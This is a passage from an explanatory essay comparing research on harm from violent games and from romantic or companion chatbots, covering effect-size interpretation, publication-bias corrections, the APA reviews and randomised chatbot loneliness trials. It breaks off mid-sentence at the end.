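# Simulated violence and simulated romance with chatbots: comparing the evidence of harm

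## What is being compared, and how harm is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write fiction and play characters on request, but the companies that run them limit what the fiction may contain, and the limits depend heavily on theme. A chatbot will usually write a bloody battle scene but will often decline to write an explicit love scene between two of the soldiers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the Claude models, bans depictions of sex acts and "erotic chats" outright, but its clause on graphic violence applies only to material that promotes, trivialises or glorifies it.

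That policy's stated purpose is to prevent real-world harm, which researchers can try to measure. They have studied violent entertainment for some sixty years and romance with chatbots for only a few. How far their results can justify a rule depends partly on the kind of rule. A category-level restriction bans a whole theme, such as erotic chat, regardless of its effect on the user. A behaviour-level restriction applies across all themes and limits what the chatbot does to the user, such as pleading with someone who is trying to log off.

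### The two activities

Simulated violence is fictional violence that a person watches in films, plays in games or writes in chatbot stories. *Screen Violence and Youth Behavior*, a review by the Workgroup on Media Violence and Violent Video Games, counts any depiction of characters or players trying to physically harm one another. But in Scientific American's *Do Violent Video Games Trigger Aggression?*, the psychologist Johannes Breuer notes that the Super Mario Bros. games are violent by some measures and not by others. The research covers watching and playing, so applying it to chatbot fiction assumes that typing out a fight affects people roughly as playing one does.

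Simulated romance is romantic or sexual exchange with a chatbot that plays a partner or lover. It usually happens with a companion chatbot, one designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship rather than for tasks. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, quotes an app advertised as a "Friend, Romantic Partner, Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend". People also use general assistants this way. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots for *The AI Amplifier Effect*, and ChatGPT was among the systems that came up most often.

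California's *SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, enacted in October 2025, covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet "a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It exempts customer-service bots and video-game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or explicit sex. New York's law of the same year refers to a chatbot's ability to remember the user's history or start conversations unprompted. California's definition is slightly broader because it has no such test, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

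Roleplay, interactive fiction in which the chatbot speaks to the user as a character, can be violent or romantic. A love scene between two invented soldiers has more in common with a battle scene in the same story than with a chatbot boyfriend who says good night every evening. Researchers separate fiction from companionship when they can. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied chats donated by adult users of the apps Character.AI and Replika. They excluded 41 of 155 transcripts that contained only storytelling, because what a user writes in a story need not reflect their own state of mind. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of chatbot users' well-being, also cautions that a romantic or sexual scene may be part of a story rather than part of a relationship. In that study, 11.8% of participants described their relationship with the chatbot in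 romantic terms.

Most research on "companions" doesn't isolate people who use chatbots for romance. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of companion roles and addiction, criticizes earlier work for rarely distinguishing a chatbot lover from, say, a chatbot therapist. Much of the evidence cited about simulated romance is therefore about companionship in general, and very little of it concerns an explicit scene in a short story.

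### The outcomes

Researchers on violent media mainly measure aggressive thoughts, aggressive behaviour, desensitisation and crime. Social psychologists usually define aggression as behaviour intended to harm another person who wants to avoid the harm, as *Is playing violent video games a risk factor for aggressive behaviour?* sets out. It ranges from name-calling and pushing to stabbing and shooting, and violence is the severe physical end of that range. Desensitisation is a weaker emotional reaction to things that used to upset someone. One way researchers test for it, described in *Desensitized gamers?*, is to record brain activity while people view painful or distressing pictures.

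A result for one of these outcomes does not carry over to another. GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour* reported that the American Psychological Association, after reviewing its 2015 resolution on violent games, described a small, reliable association with aggressive outcomes "such as yelling and pushing" and no conclusive link with more serious violence. "Aggression" in this finding therefore does not mean assault.

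Studies of simulated romance usually measure loneliness, dependence, displaced human contact, depression and self-harm. Loneliness here means the gap between the social connection a person wants and what they feel they have, so someone with plenty of company can still score high. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for comfort and feeling distress when it is absent or changed. Problematic use means use that a person finds hard to control and that disrupts other parts of life. Many questionnaires blur the two. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that researchers either adapt scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction or write their own, and that some of the new scales risk mixing emotional dependence with practical reliance on a useful tool. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement,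 and reported findings*, found the same confusion across 51 publications, in which attachment, problematic use and dependence refer to different processes. Yan rated 16 of the 22 empirical studies among them as weaker evidence, though these are one person's ratings.

The choice of measure can change the answer a lot. Of the 114 conversations that Nguyen and colleagues kept, 63.2% contained at least one behaviour related to emotional overreliance, their term for reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. Observable harm appeared in 10.5%. Counting all overreliance-related behaviour as harm would make harm look six times as common. The measure can also reverse the direction of the association with loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used chatbots for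 companionship were less lonely, but that among those users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier.

A more fundamental difference is that studies of violent media mostly measure harm to others, such as hitting a classmate, while studies of companion chatbots mostly measure harm to the user. Statistics can show that two associations are equally strong, but not that a shove and a month of increased loneliness are equally bad, or that a company is equally justified in preventing both.

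### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to, for example, a violent or a non-violent game. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them is good evidence that the game caused it. But trials are less realistic, because they tend to be short and no ethics board would let researchers assign a fourteen-year-old to a year-long romance with a chatbot.

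Randomisation also supports causal claims only about differences between the randomly assigned groups. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which chatbot users ended up no different overall from the control group in loneliness or social health. Within the chatbot group, people who saw the bot as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This second finding is a correlation, because participants were not randomly assigned to see the chatbot as human.

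A follow-up study measures the same people at two or more times without assigning them to any treatment. This lets researchers see whether the exposure or the behavior came first, and compare children who were equally aggressive at the start. A survey taken once shows which things occur together and, if the sample is representative, how common they are, but it can't show which came first. The Guangzhou survey had neither repeated measurements nor a random sample, so the researchers declined to draw conclusions about cause or about how widespread the pattern is.

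Case reports and interviews provide the most detail but are the hardest to generalize from. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a chatbot character and withdrew from offline life before he died by suicide. Such a case can reveal a possible route to harm that nobody had thought to look for, but it can't show how often that route leads to harm or what would have happened without the chatbot. Interviews have a similar limit. Pang and colleagues accepted only people who were still in a relationship with a chatbot and regularly posted about it, which excluded everyone who had quit, happily or not.

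Every study without random assignment is open to confounding and reverse causation. Confounding occurs when a third factor produces the association: a violent home might push a boy towards both violent games and fights. Reverse causation occurs when the supposed effect is really the cause. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* argues that lonely people may seek out companion chatbots as safe, always-available substitutes for human contact. A survey would then find lonely users even if the chatbot did nothing to them. Causation may also run both ways. The scoping review of mental health harms cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of studies, that linked chatbot use to later loneliness and loneliness to later use across 21 papers.

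This matters more for romance than for violence, because the romance literature has fewer trials. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes research on romantic chatbots as at an early stage and reliant on observational data. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, another scoping review, treats dependence and displaced human contact as documented in some subgroups but not yet measured as causal effects across a population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health issue, but noted that systematic studies were lacking. With so little research, the absence of clear evidence could mean that the harm is small or that it has not been measured.

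Publication bias also distorts the evidence by inflating the average published effect. Journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results than null ones, and a small study reaches significance only if its estimate happens to be large. The main remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data. This stops them from trying ten analyses and reporting only the one that gave a significant result.

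### Reading an effect size of 0.08

An effect size is a standard measure of how strong a difference or association is, and the two common ones are d and r. Researchers calculate d by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical spread of individual scores. The correlation r shows how well one measurement predicts another, and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. For two groups of equal size, r converts to d by the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²).

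*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) lists familiar effects that give a sense of scale. The correlation (r) is about 0.11 between taking antihistamines and relief from a runny nose, 0.14 between taking ibuprofen or similar drugs and pain relief, and 0.67 between sex and height.

An effect size of 0.08 comes up constantly in arguments about games. The social psychologist Jay Hull and colleagues arrived at it by pooling 24 studies of violent games and physical aggression. Treated as an r, it converts in three ways:

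- Squared, it is 0.0064, so violent play "explains" about 0.6% of the variance in aggression.
- As a d it is about 0.16, so the average player of violent games scores about a sixth of a standard deviation above the average non-player.
- As a split, it is 54 to 46. The formula is 50 + 100r/2.

A hypothetical group of 200 teenagers, 100 who play violent games and 100 who don't, can be divided into a more aggressive half and a less aggressive half. If the games had no effect on aggression, each half would contain 50 players and 50 non-players.

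| | More aggressive half | Less aggressive half |
|---|---|---|
| Play violent games | 54 | 46 |
| Do not play them | 46 | 54 |

The table is built to divide players into even halves, so the 54% is not the share of players who become aggressive. Funder and Ozer note in a footnote that for scores on a continuous scale, dividing by 3 instead of 2 gives a closer approximation, which would make the split about 53 to 47.

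They also object strongly to the first conversion, which squares the correlation to get the share of variance explained. If you toss a nickel and a dime and keep each coin that lands heads, the dime explains 80% of the variance in your winnings and the nickel 20%, even though a dime is worth only twice as much as a nickel. Squaring exaggerates the gap between big and small effects, so saying that a correlation of 0.08 explains "only 0.6%" of the variance makes it sound more negligible than it is.

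In an earlier study by Hull, with an effect size of 0.083, schools sent 4.8% of children who rarely played violent games to the principal for fighting over eight months, compared with 9% of frequent players. The rate nearly doubled, but if the two groups were equal in size, those percentages work out to an r of 0.08. The same effect can therefore sound trivial or alarming depending on how it is expressed. If the games caused the difference, a million frequent players would include about 42,000 extra children sent to the principal for fighting.

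The usual argument for taking small effects seriously is that they add up over many people or many occasions. Funder and Ozer borrow an example from baseball, where a batter's skill correlates with the result of a single at-bat at only about 0.06, but a player bats about 550 times a season, so the difference between good and bad hitters becomes obvious. This example doesn't establish whether the effects of games add up in the same way. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, insist that anyone who claims an effect accumulates has to show it, because people also get used to things and a repeated effect can fade.

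A small correlation may also reflect no real effect. In large data sets nearly everything correlates slightly with everything else, which psychologists call "crud". Ferguson and Heene (2021), in *Providing a Lower-Bound Estimate for Psychology's Crud Factor*, took variables with little or no theoretical connection to aggression and correlated them with delinquency and conduct problems in two large surveys. Some of the correlations approached or exceeded 0.10. They advise against reading anything below that as support for a hypothesis, which would rule out 0.08. The comparison isn't quite fair, because theirs were simple correlations, while Hull's team used only studies that had already adjusted for things like age and earlier aggression. That adjustment should remove some of the crud, though probably not all. Christopher Ferguson, a long-standing critic of the games research, suspects that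 flaws in study design account for the effect that remains.

Detecting small effects also requires large samples. Funder and Ozer estimate that distinguishing a correlation (r) of 0.10 from zero takes about 400 participants, and an r of 0.05 takes 1,500. By the same calculation, an r of 0.08 takes about 600. A companion chatbot trial with 150 people that finds no harm therefore doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one debated in video game research.

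## Laboratory experiments on violent games

Most laboratory experiments on violent games test a theory called the General Aggression Model. Anderson and Bushman (2002) presented it in *Human Aggression* as a framework that unifies several narrower theories. These include social learning theory, in which people copy behaviour they have watched, and excitation transfer theory, in which excitement from one event carries over into the next.

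### The General Aggression Model and its rival

Suppose a boy plays a shooter for half an hour, and then someone bumps into him in a school hallway. According to the model, the game has primed hostile thoughts, making them come to mind more easily. It has also raised his heart rate and perhaps put him in a bad mood. Anderson and Bushman call these internal states cognition, arousal and affect, and propose that a situation influences aggression through them. The boy then judges whether the bump was an accident, a step called appraisal. Because hostile thoughts are already active, he is more likely to take the bump as deliberate and shove back, though he may reconsider and let it go.

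The theory predicts that the effect of a single session fades quickly, but its more worrying claim is that repeated play has lasting effects. An article in Health Progress, a Catholic health care journal, compares this to practising multiplication tables, where each session's lesson fades but enough sessions make it stick. On this account, the child starts to read ambiguous slights as hostile, approves more of aggression as a way to settle conflicts, and grows more confident that it will work. Repeated gore may also dull the child's reaction to other people's pain.

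Christopher Ferguson and colleagues proposed a rival theory called the catalyst model. In their account, an inherited temperament and a harsh or violent family make some people prone to aggression, and stress sets off particular aggressive acts. These people also tend to like violent games. A game might influence the style of an attack, such as the choice of weapon, but not whether the attack happens.

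The General Aggression Model and the catalyst model both predict that surveys will find more aggression among players of violent games, so surveys can't distinguish between them. In an experiment, random assignment balances temperament and family background across the groups, and only the General Aggression Model then predicts that the violent-game group will behave more aggressively. A null result would remove the main reason for preferring that model, though it wouldn't prove the catalyst model right about families.

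### Noise blasts and hot sauce

In the standard experiment, one group plays a violent game, the other plays a non-violent one, and everyone then gets a chance to do something unpleasant to a stranger. In the experiments covered by two major meta-analyses, playing time ranged from 4 minutes to 2 hours, with a median of 15 minutes (Kühn, Kugler and colleagues, 2018, *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*). Most of the researchers measured aggression directly afterwards.

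Researchers can't let participants hit each other, so they measure aggression with milder substitutes. The best known is the competitive reaction time task, or noise-blast task. The participant believes he is racing another person to press a button and the loser of each round will hear a burst of noise. Before each round, he chooses the noise for his opponent, who usually doesn't exist. Millisecond's *Competitive Reaction Time Task*, a ready-made software version, takes about ten minutes and has variants that let participants set the loudness of the blast, its length or both. In the hot-sauce task, the participant decides how much hot sauce someone who dislikes spicy food will have to eat. *The News Media, Public Education and Public Policy Committee*, a document from the American Psychological Association's media psychology division (Division 46), groups these tasks with a similar one involving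 ice water and describes them all as measures of "relatively minor acts of aggression".

Even that description assumes that the participant wants to hurt the other person. Someone might choose a loud blast because he is competitive and hopes to distract his opponent.

The noise-blast task also has a scoring problem. Each round produces a loudness and a length, and researchers have to turn the results from every round into one score. They can average the loudness, average the length, multiply the two, use only the first round, use only rounds after a loss, or count how often someone chose the maximum. If the violent-game group picks louder but shorter blasts, it is more aggressive by average loudness and less aggressive by average length. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) cites a review that counted more than 150 scoring strategies in published work.

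By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. If a game has no effect, a researcher who tests five unrelated scores therefore has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant result, and one who tests ten has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^k for k scores). Real scores from one session overlap, so the true figures are lower, but they are still above 5%. Psychiatric Times' *New evidence suggests media violence effects may be minimal* notes that researchers can unconsciously, and in good faith, drift towards the outcomes that fit their hypothesis.

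*The competitive reaction time task* (2019) defends the task, arguing that its flexibility lets researchers test a wide range of questions. *Analytic flexibility* found that the task's relations with personality traits varied only slightly with the scoring method. But slight variation can matter a lot when the disputed effect is also small. Researchers can avoid this problem by preregistering a single scoring method.

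The choice of games causes trouble too. A violent shooter and a non-violent puzzle game may also differ in difficulty, pace and competitiveness, and any of these could leave a player irritable. Hilgard (2019), in *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*, examined violence and difficulty as separate factors and found that neither affected aggressive behaviour. (The digit ratio is a comparison of finger lengths that some researchers use as a rough marker of testosterone before birth. It made no difference either.)

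Many experimenters ask a few people to rate a violent and a nonviolent game beforehand, find no significant difference in qualities such as difficulty, and declare the games matched. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues object in *How Much Evidence Is p > .05?* that a non-significant difference isn't evidence of no difference, because a test with few raters can easily miss a real one. They make the same objection to critics of this research, who often present their own non-significant results as proof that violent games have no effect.

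### Pooling the experiments, and correcting for the missing ones

*Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010), by Anderson, Bushman and colleagues, is the most cited meta-analysis in the field. It covers aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, physiological arousal, empathy and desensitisation, and helpful behaviour, and applies stricter quality criteria than earlier meta-analyses. It reports harmful effects on aggressive thoughts, feelings and behaviour across experiments, one-off surveys and follow-up studies. The effect size (r) for aggressive behaviour in experiments was 0.21. It also reports larger effects in better experiments and little evidence of publication bias.

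In 2017 Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder reanalysed the same data and disagreed with the last two points. Hilgard summarised their case on his blog, Crystal Prison Zone (2017). They started with a funnel plot, which sets each study's effect size against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely and evenly around the true effect, and large ones should cluster near it. In the experiments on aggressive behaviour, however, larger samples showed smaller effects, the pattern expected when small studies with null results are missing. An unusual number of p-values also fell between 0.01 and 0.05, just inside the limit for significance.

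Selection for significant results looked worst among the experiments that Anderson's team had rated as best practice, where nearly all the non-significant results were missing. This could also explain why those experiments found larger effects than the others.

Methods of correcting for missing studies rest on different assumptions about what is missing. Anderson's team had used trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies until the funnel is symmetrical. *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments*, a conference abstract on the reanalysis, lists the newer methods. Two of them, PET and PEESE, fit a line relating effect size to imprecision, then extend it to a hypothetical study with no imprecision. A third, p-curve, uses only the significant results. If an effect is real, very small p-values should be more common than ones just under 0.05. If there is no effect, the curve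 should be flat. For the best-practice experiments it was roughly flat, which Hilgard notes could mean no effect, or a real effect plus some selective analysis.

The table below shows how much the answer depends on the method. The last column uses the even-split conversion, in which 50 out of 100 means no effect.

| Estimate for aggressive behaviour in experiments | r | Violent-game players in the more aggressive half |
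|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.21 | 60.5 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.18 | 59 |
| Highest estimate in the reanalysis | 0.15 | 57.5 |
| P-curve | 0.08 | 54 |
| Lowest estimate in the reanalysis | 0.02 | 51 |

Hilgard also calculated that an experiment needs about 140 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a one-tailed test if the uncorrected figure is right, and about 960 if p-curve is right. Four out of five of the best-practice experiments had fewer than 140. He wrote, "I suspect that we know very little" about the short-term causal effects on behaviour.

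Bushman and Anderson, two of the original team, replied with the methodologist Sven Kepes in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*. According to Hilgard, they removed outliers, reran trim-and-fill, averaged the five most precise studies, and fitted a model that assumes fixed probabilities of publication for null results. They conceded that selective publishing had "adversely affected our cumulative knowledge" of the subject. But most of their corrected estimates stayed fairly close to the original, so they concluded that the published effects were only modestly too large.

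Hilgard answered that trim-and-fill is known to under-correct and that averaging the five most precise studies removes only a little of the bias. He said he was less sure about the model with fixed probabilities. His criticism of trim-and-fill is strong, but it doesn't establish that the true effect is near 0.02, because the newer corrections also rest on assumptions. The exchange did settle that some publication bias exists, which was played down in the 2010 meta-analysis. Hilgard thought new data would help more than further corrections, and he announced that he was preparing a preregistered replication with Douglas Gentile of Iowa State University, who regards media violence as a risk factor.

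### Two months of Grand Theft Auto

Even with these corrections, a 15-minute session can't provide evidence about habitual play. Habitual play is central to the General Aggression Model, but very few experiments have lasted long enough to test its effects. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) criticised a paper co-written by Bushman for calling a three-day experiment "long-term" in its title. He added that the participants played again on each day, so the researchers were still measuring immediate effects.

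Kühn and colleagues ran a much longer trial in Germany. They recruited 90 adults aged 18 to 45 who had played few or no video games in the previous six months, and randomly assigned them to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group played Grand Theft Auto V, whose players advance by committing violence, and another played The Sims 3, a game about running a household. The third played nothing and didn't know it was a control group. The researchers asked both gaming groups to play at least 30 minutes a day, and participants averaged 35 hours of Grand Theft Auto or 32 of The Sims. Seventy-seven people completed the eight weeks, with 25 in the Grand Theft Auto group, 24 in the Sims group and 28 in the control group.

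The researchers tested participants before the eight weeks, just after them and two months later. They held the second round at least a day after the last gaming session because they suspected that priming lasts only minutes and wanted to measure any effects that remained after it faded. The 52 measures covered aggression, empathy, impulsivity, depression, anxiety and mental control. Comparing the Grand Theft Auto group with each of the other two groups at both later times gave 52 × 4 = 208 statistical tests.

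Kühn's team ran 208 tests, of which about ten should be significant by chance alone. They found eight significant results. Only three of these pointed towards harm, and none of the eight remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

In a word-completion test, people fill in the gaps in words that can become either aggressive or harmless, as "ki__" can become "kill" or "kiss". The share of aggressive words rose from 0.11 to 0.19 in the Grand Theft Auto group and from 0.12 to 0.19 in the group that played no game. The rise in the Sims group, from 0.15 to 0.17, was significantly smaller than in the Grand Theft Auto group. Without the no-game group, this difference would have looked like the effect that the model predicts.

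Kühn and colleagues overstate their findings when they call them "strong evidence" against harmful effects in adults. They computed Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". Just after the eight weeks, the data were on average only 2.6 to 2.8 times as likely under "no effect", evidence that the researchers themselves call "not massive". By their calculation, the trial could reliably detect an effect (r) of 0.16 in a single test, or 0.22 after the strictest correction. It should therefore have detected an effect as large as the 0.21 in the 2010 meta-analysis, at least before correction, but it could easily have missed the 0.08 from p-curve.

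The sample also limits the result. The researchers excluded people under 18 and people with psychological problems, but most of the public argument is about vulnerable young teenagers. The researchers say that children still need a separate study.

Two earlier trials also lasted longer than a single sitting. In one, people aged 14 to 68 played a violent online game for four weeks and showed no change in aggressive beliefs or arguments compared with people who hadn't played. In the other, participants played an earlier Grand Theft Auto for 12 hours over three weeks and afterwards had somewhat more favourable attitudes to violence. As Kühn's team notes, nobody had measured those attitudes beforehand, so the study can't show that they changed.

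### The American Psychological Association's reviews

In 2015, while this argument went on, an APA task force reported that violent games were associated with more aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, more desensitisation and less empathy. It found too few studies to judge whether the games led to crime. Mark Appelbaum, who chaired the task force, called the link with aggression "one of the most studied and best established in the field", according to PsyPost's *Review confirms link between violent video games and aggression*. The task force said that aggression usually comes from an accumulation of risk factors, and that violent games are one of many. The APA adopted a resolution on that basis in August.

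Ferguson and two colleagues tried to reproduce the task force's meta-analysis and had difficulty doing so. In *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* (2020), they report that some of the included studies seemed to have no relevant data and that the task force had left out many available ones. Their own analysis gave different answers for different outcomes:

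- For aggressive behaviour, and for helpful behaviour, the relationship with violent games was negligible.
- For aggressive thoughts and feelings it was small.
- For desensitisation it was stronger.

They also concluded that weak methods and researchers' expectations had inflated the effects, especially in experiments.

Critics of the games research reported the desensitisation result themselves, so they can't easily attribute it to the other side's bias. But the result doesn't clearly support the General Aggression Model either. The model treats desensitisation as a route to aggressive behaviour, and the same analysis found almost no effect on that behaviour. Either desensitisation contributes little to aggression, or the behavioural tests are too crude to detect its effect.

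Experiments on desensitisation have also produced conflicting results. *Kill the Enemy*, a recent review, describes studies in which violent games reduced the P300, a brain response that appears about a third of a second after a striking image. It also describes studies that found no significant difference in heart rate or skin conductance between people playing violent and non-violent versions of the same game. These are better comparisons because the two versions differ in little except the violence. In *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect*, researchers assigned people to a violent or a non-violent game and then showed them violent and neutral pictures. Participants rated the violent pictures about 74 points more unpleasant than the neutral ones on a 100-point scale, and playing the violent game didn't reduce their reaction. Markey, Ferguson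 and Hopkins, in *Video Game Play*, go further and list desensitisation among the myths about games. That is hard to reconcile with the stronger relationship that Ferguson and his colleagues reported in the re-evaluation, unless most of that relationship comes from flawed studies.

The APA reviewed its 2015 resolution in 2020 and kept the main finding. The gaming site Gamepur quotes the APA's report as describing an effect that is "consistent and, on average, small". Because politicians and journalists had been citing the resolution after mass shootings, the APA added a warning that blaming violence on video games was "not scientifically sound".

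News coverage tended to treat insufficient evidence of a link as evidence that there was none. GamesIndustry.biz reported the APA's position as "no causal link" between violent games and violent behaviour, when the APA had said that there was insufficient evidence for such a link. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024) criticises this misreading and argues that the experiments leave the question of violence open. That is correct, partly because no experiment could settle the question, since researchers can measure how much hot sauce a participant gives another person but cannot measure assault in a laboratory.

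### Where defenders and critics still differ

Defenders and critics both say that the best studies support them. Anderson's team found larger effects in the experiments it rated highly. Ferguson, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2020), says that well-designed studies with standardised measures "almost never" find harm. Both can say this because they grade quality differently, and each graded the studies already knowing the results. Hilgard's finding that null results had dropped out of the "best" group is a good reason to distrust such grading. A large preregistered experiment would be more persuasive than either set of grades.

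Researchers also disagree about how much a small effect on minor aggression matters. *Screen Violence and Youth Behavior* finds the laboratory evidence of short-term harm "compelling". Gentile told Scientific American that media violence is neither the biggest risk factor for aggression nor the smallest, "but it's worth paying attention to". In 2017 the APA's own media psychology division urged officials and reporters to stop linking games to serious violence. The division's statement, *News Media, Public Education and Public Policy Committee*, by Ferguson, Klisinan and colleagues, notes that it is not official APA policy. Washington State Magazine's *The evidence that video game violence leads to real world aggression* points out that the statement conflicts with the 2015 resolution less than it seems to, because the division addressed "serious" aggression and the resolution covered minor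 aggression too.

The experiments suggest that a violent game may make people slightly more aggressive in minor ways for a short time. The effect (r) is between about zero and 0.2, probably in the lower half of that range. The experiments provide little evidence that the effect builds into a habit, although only a few researchers have looked. Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues (2022), in *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect*, doubt that such artificial set-ups reveal much about ordinary play. Hilgard criticised the experiments but left the follow-up studies of children out of his reanalysis. There were too few of them to test for publication bias, and he found it more plausible that hundreds of hours of play over a year could change someone than that 15 minutes could.

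## Randomised trials of companion chatbots

In trials of companion chatbots, researchers usually ask participants to chat every day for two to four weeks, far longer than the 15 minutes typical of a game experiment. The trials are relevant to two theories about how this chatting affects people.

### Relief and displacement

According to the relief theory, people feel lonely partly because nobody responds to them, so a chatbot that responds can make them less lonely. For example, a student who has just moved to a new city might tell a chatbot about her bad day, get an attentive answer within seconds, feel heard and go to bed less lonely. She may also be calmer and friendlier with her flatmates the next morning.

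According to the displacement theory, a user turns to a chatbot instead of her friends because it is available at 2 a.m., has no troubles of its own and tends to agree with her. Calling a friend takes more effort and might end in an argument, so she calls less often. Her friendships weaken, and she comes to need the chatbot for comfort. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a non-randomised study, describes this as a "social displacement pathway" from chatbot use to lower well-being.

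Both theories could be right over different periods, since a chatbot might relieve loneliness at first but leave its user with fewer friends months later. A trial that measures loneliness just after a chat therefore provides little evidence about displacement. To test for displacement, a trial needs to run for weeks and measure how often participants see other people.

Loneliness could also rise without any displacement. In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the published plan for a large French trial, the economists Louis Fréget, Ariell Reshef and Claudia Senik suggest that daily conversations about personal problems might make people brood on them.

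### Relief after one chat, and after two weeks

The best evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a working paper later published under the same title in the Journal of Consumer Research (2026). In one experiment, people spent a session with an AI companion, with another person or on something else, such as watching YouTube. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the human did, and more than YouTube did. In another, which De Freitas presented at a seminar summarised in Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), people talked daily for a week to a chatbot designed to be caring, and their loneliness also fell. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that a deliberately unhelpful bot had no such effect, which suggests that the relief comes from the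 quality of the replies and not just from having something to do.

The marketing scholar Erik Hermann, who wasn't involved in the experiments, told Chana Schoenberger of the Stanford Social Innovation Review that they provided the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness". The word "momentary" is apt because the experiments show that people feel better after a conversation, but a week is too short to find out whether they have stopped calling their friends.

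Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, ran a longer trial for a thesis. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot that Li's team had designed based on findings about what makes relationships supportive. Others texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the control group wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely, as UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports. Sam eased negative moods but did no more for loneliness than the journal did.

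This result is compatible with De Freitas's. Li told 404 Media that people feel better if researchers ask them right after a chat. The improvement apparently doesn't build up from day to day.

Comparing the chatbot with a peer set a high bar, though, because someone in the same year at the same university may become a friend. The trial is good evidence that a lonely student with a choice should text the other student. It is weaker evidence about someone who has nobody to text, for whom the realistic alternative is closer to the journal.

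Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, ran the 21-day trial mentioned earlier, in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games for at least ten minutes a day. The trial found no overall effect, which counts against both theories, or at least against large effects in either direction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A daily habit is much weaker than emotional dependence, but the finding shows why a trial needs a comparison activity, because without the word games, any lingering use of the chatbot might have looked like a sign of addiction.

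One trial did find relief from loneliness that lasted longer than a chat. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes 120 college students with severe loneliness, some of whom the researchers assigned to use the companion app Replika. Those students followed a detailed plan that combined deep conversation with psychological assessments and help with their studies. Any of these might have helped, so the trial is stronger evidence for a structured programme than for companionship.

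### Nine groups and 981 people

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran a bigger trial together. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks as they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, about 11 per person per day. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

The trial divided participants into nine groups of about 109 people, one for each combination of three modes and three types of conversation. Participants typed to a chatbot, spoke to one with a neutral voice or spoke to one with a more engaging voice. Within each mode, some discussed personal matters, some discussed non-personal topics and the rest talked about whatever they liked. The trial measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

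The assigned mode and conversation type made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in.

Only the result about modes and conversation types comes from random assignment. The team didn't assign participants an amount of time to chat, so heavy users differed from light users in whatever led them to chat more. For example, if a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, he will probably chat more and be lonelier at the end of the month. Adjusting for his initial loneliness can't account for the break-up, because it happened later. The same problem affects the team's finding that people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it were more dependent on it.

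The paper's main results also changed between versions. In March 2025, the team reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to be associated with less loneliness and dependence than text chatbots, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. The October 2025 revision, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that voice is better or worse for people is relying on the older analysis.

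How small an effect could the trial have found? For two equal groups of n people, the smallest d that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

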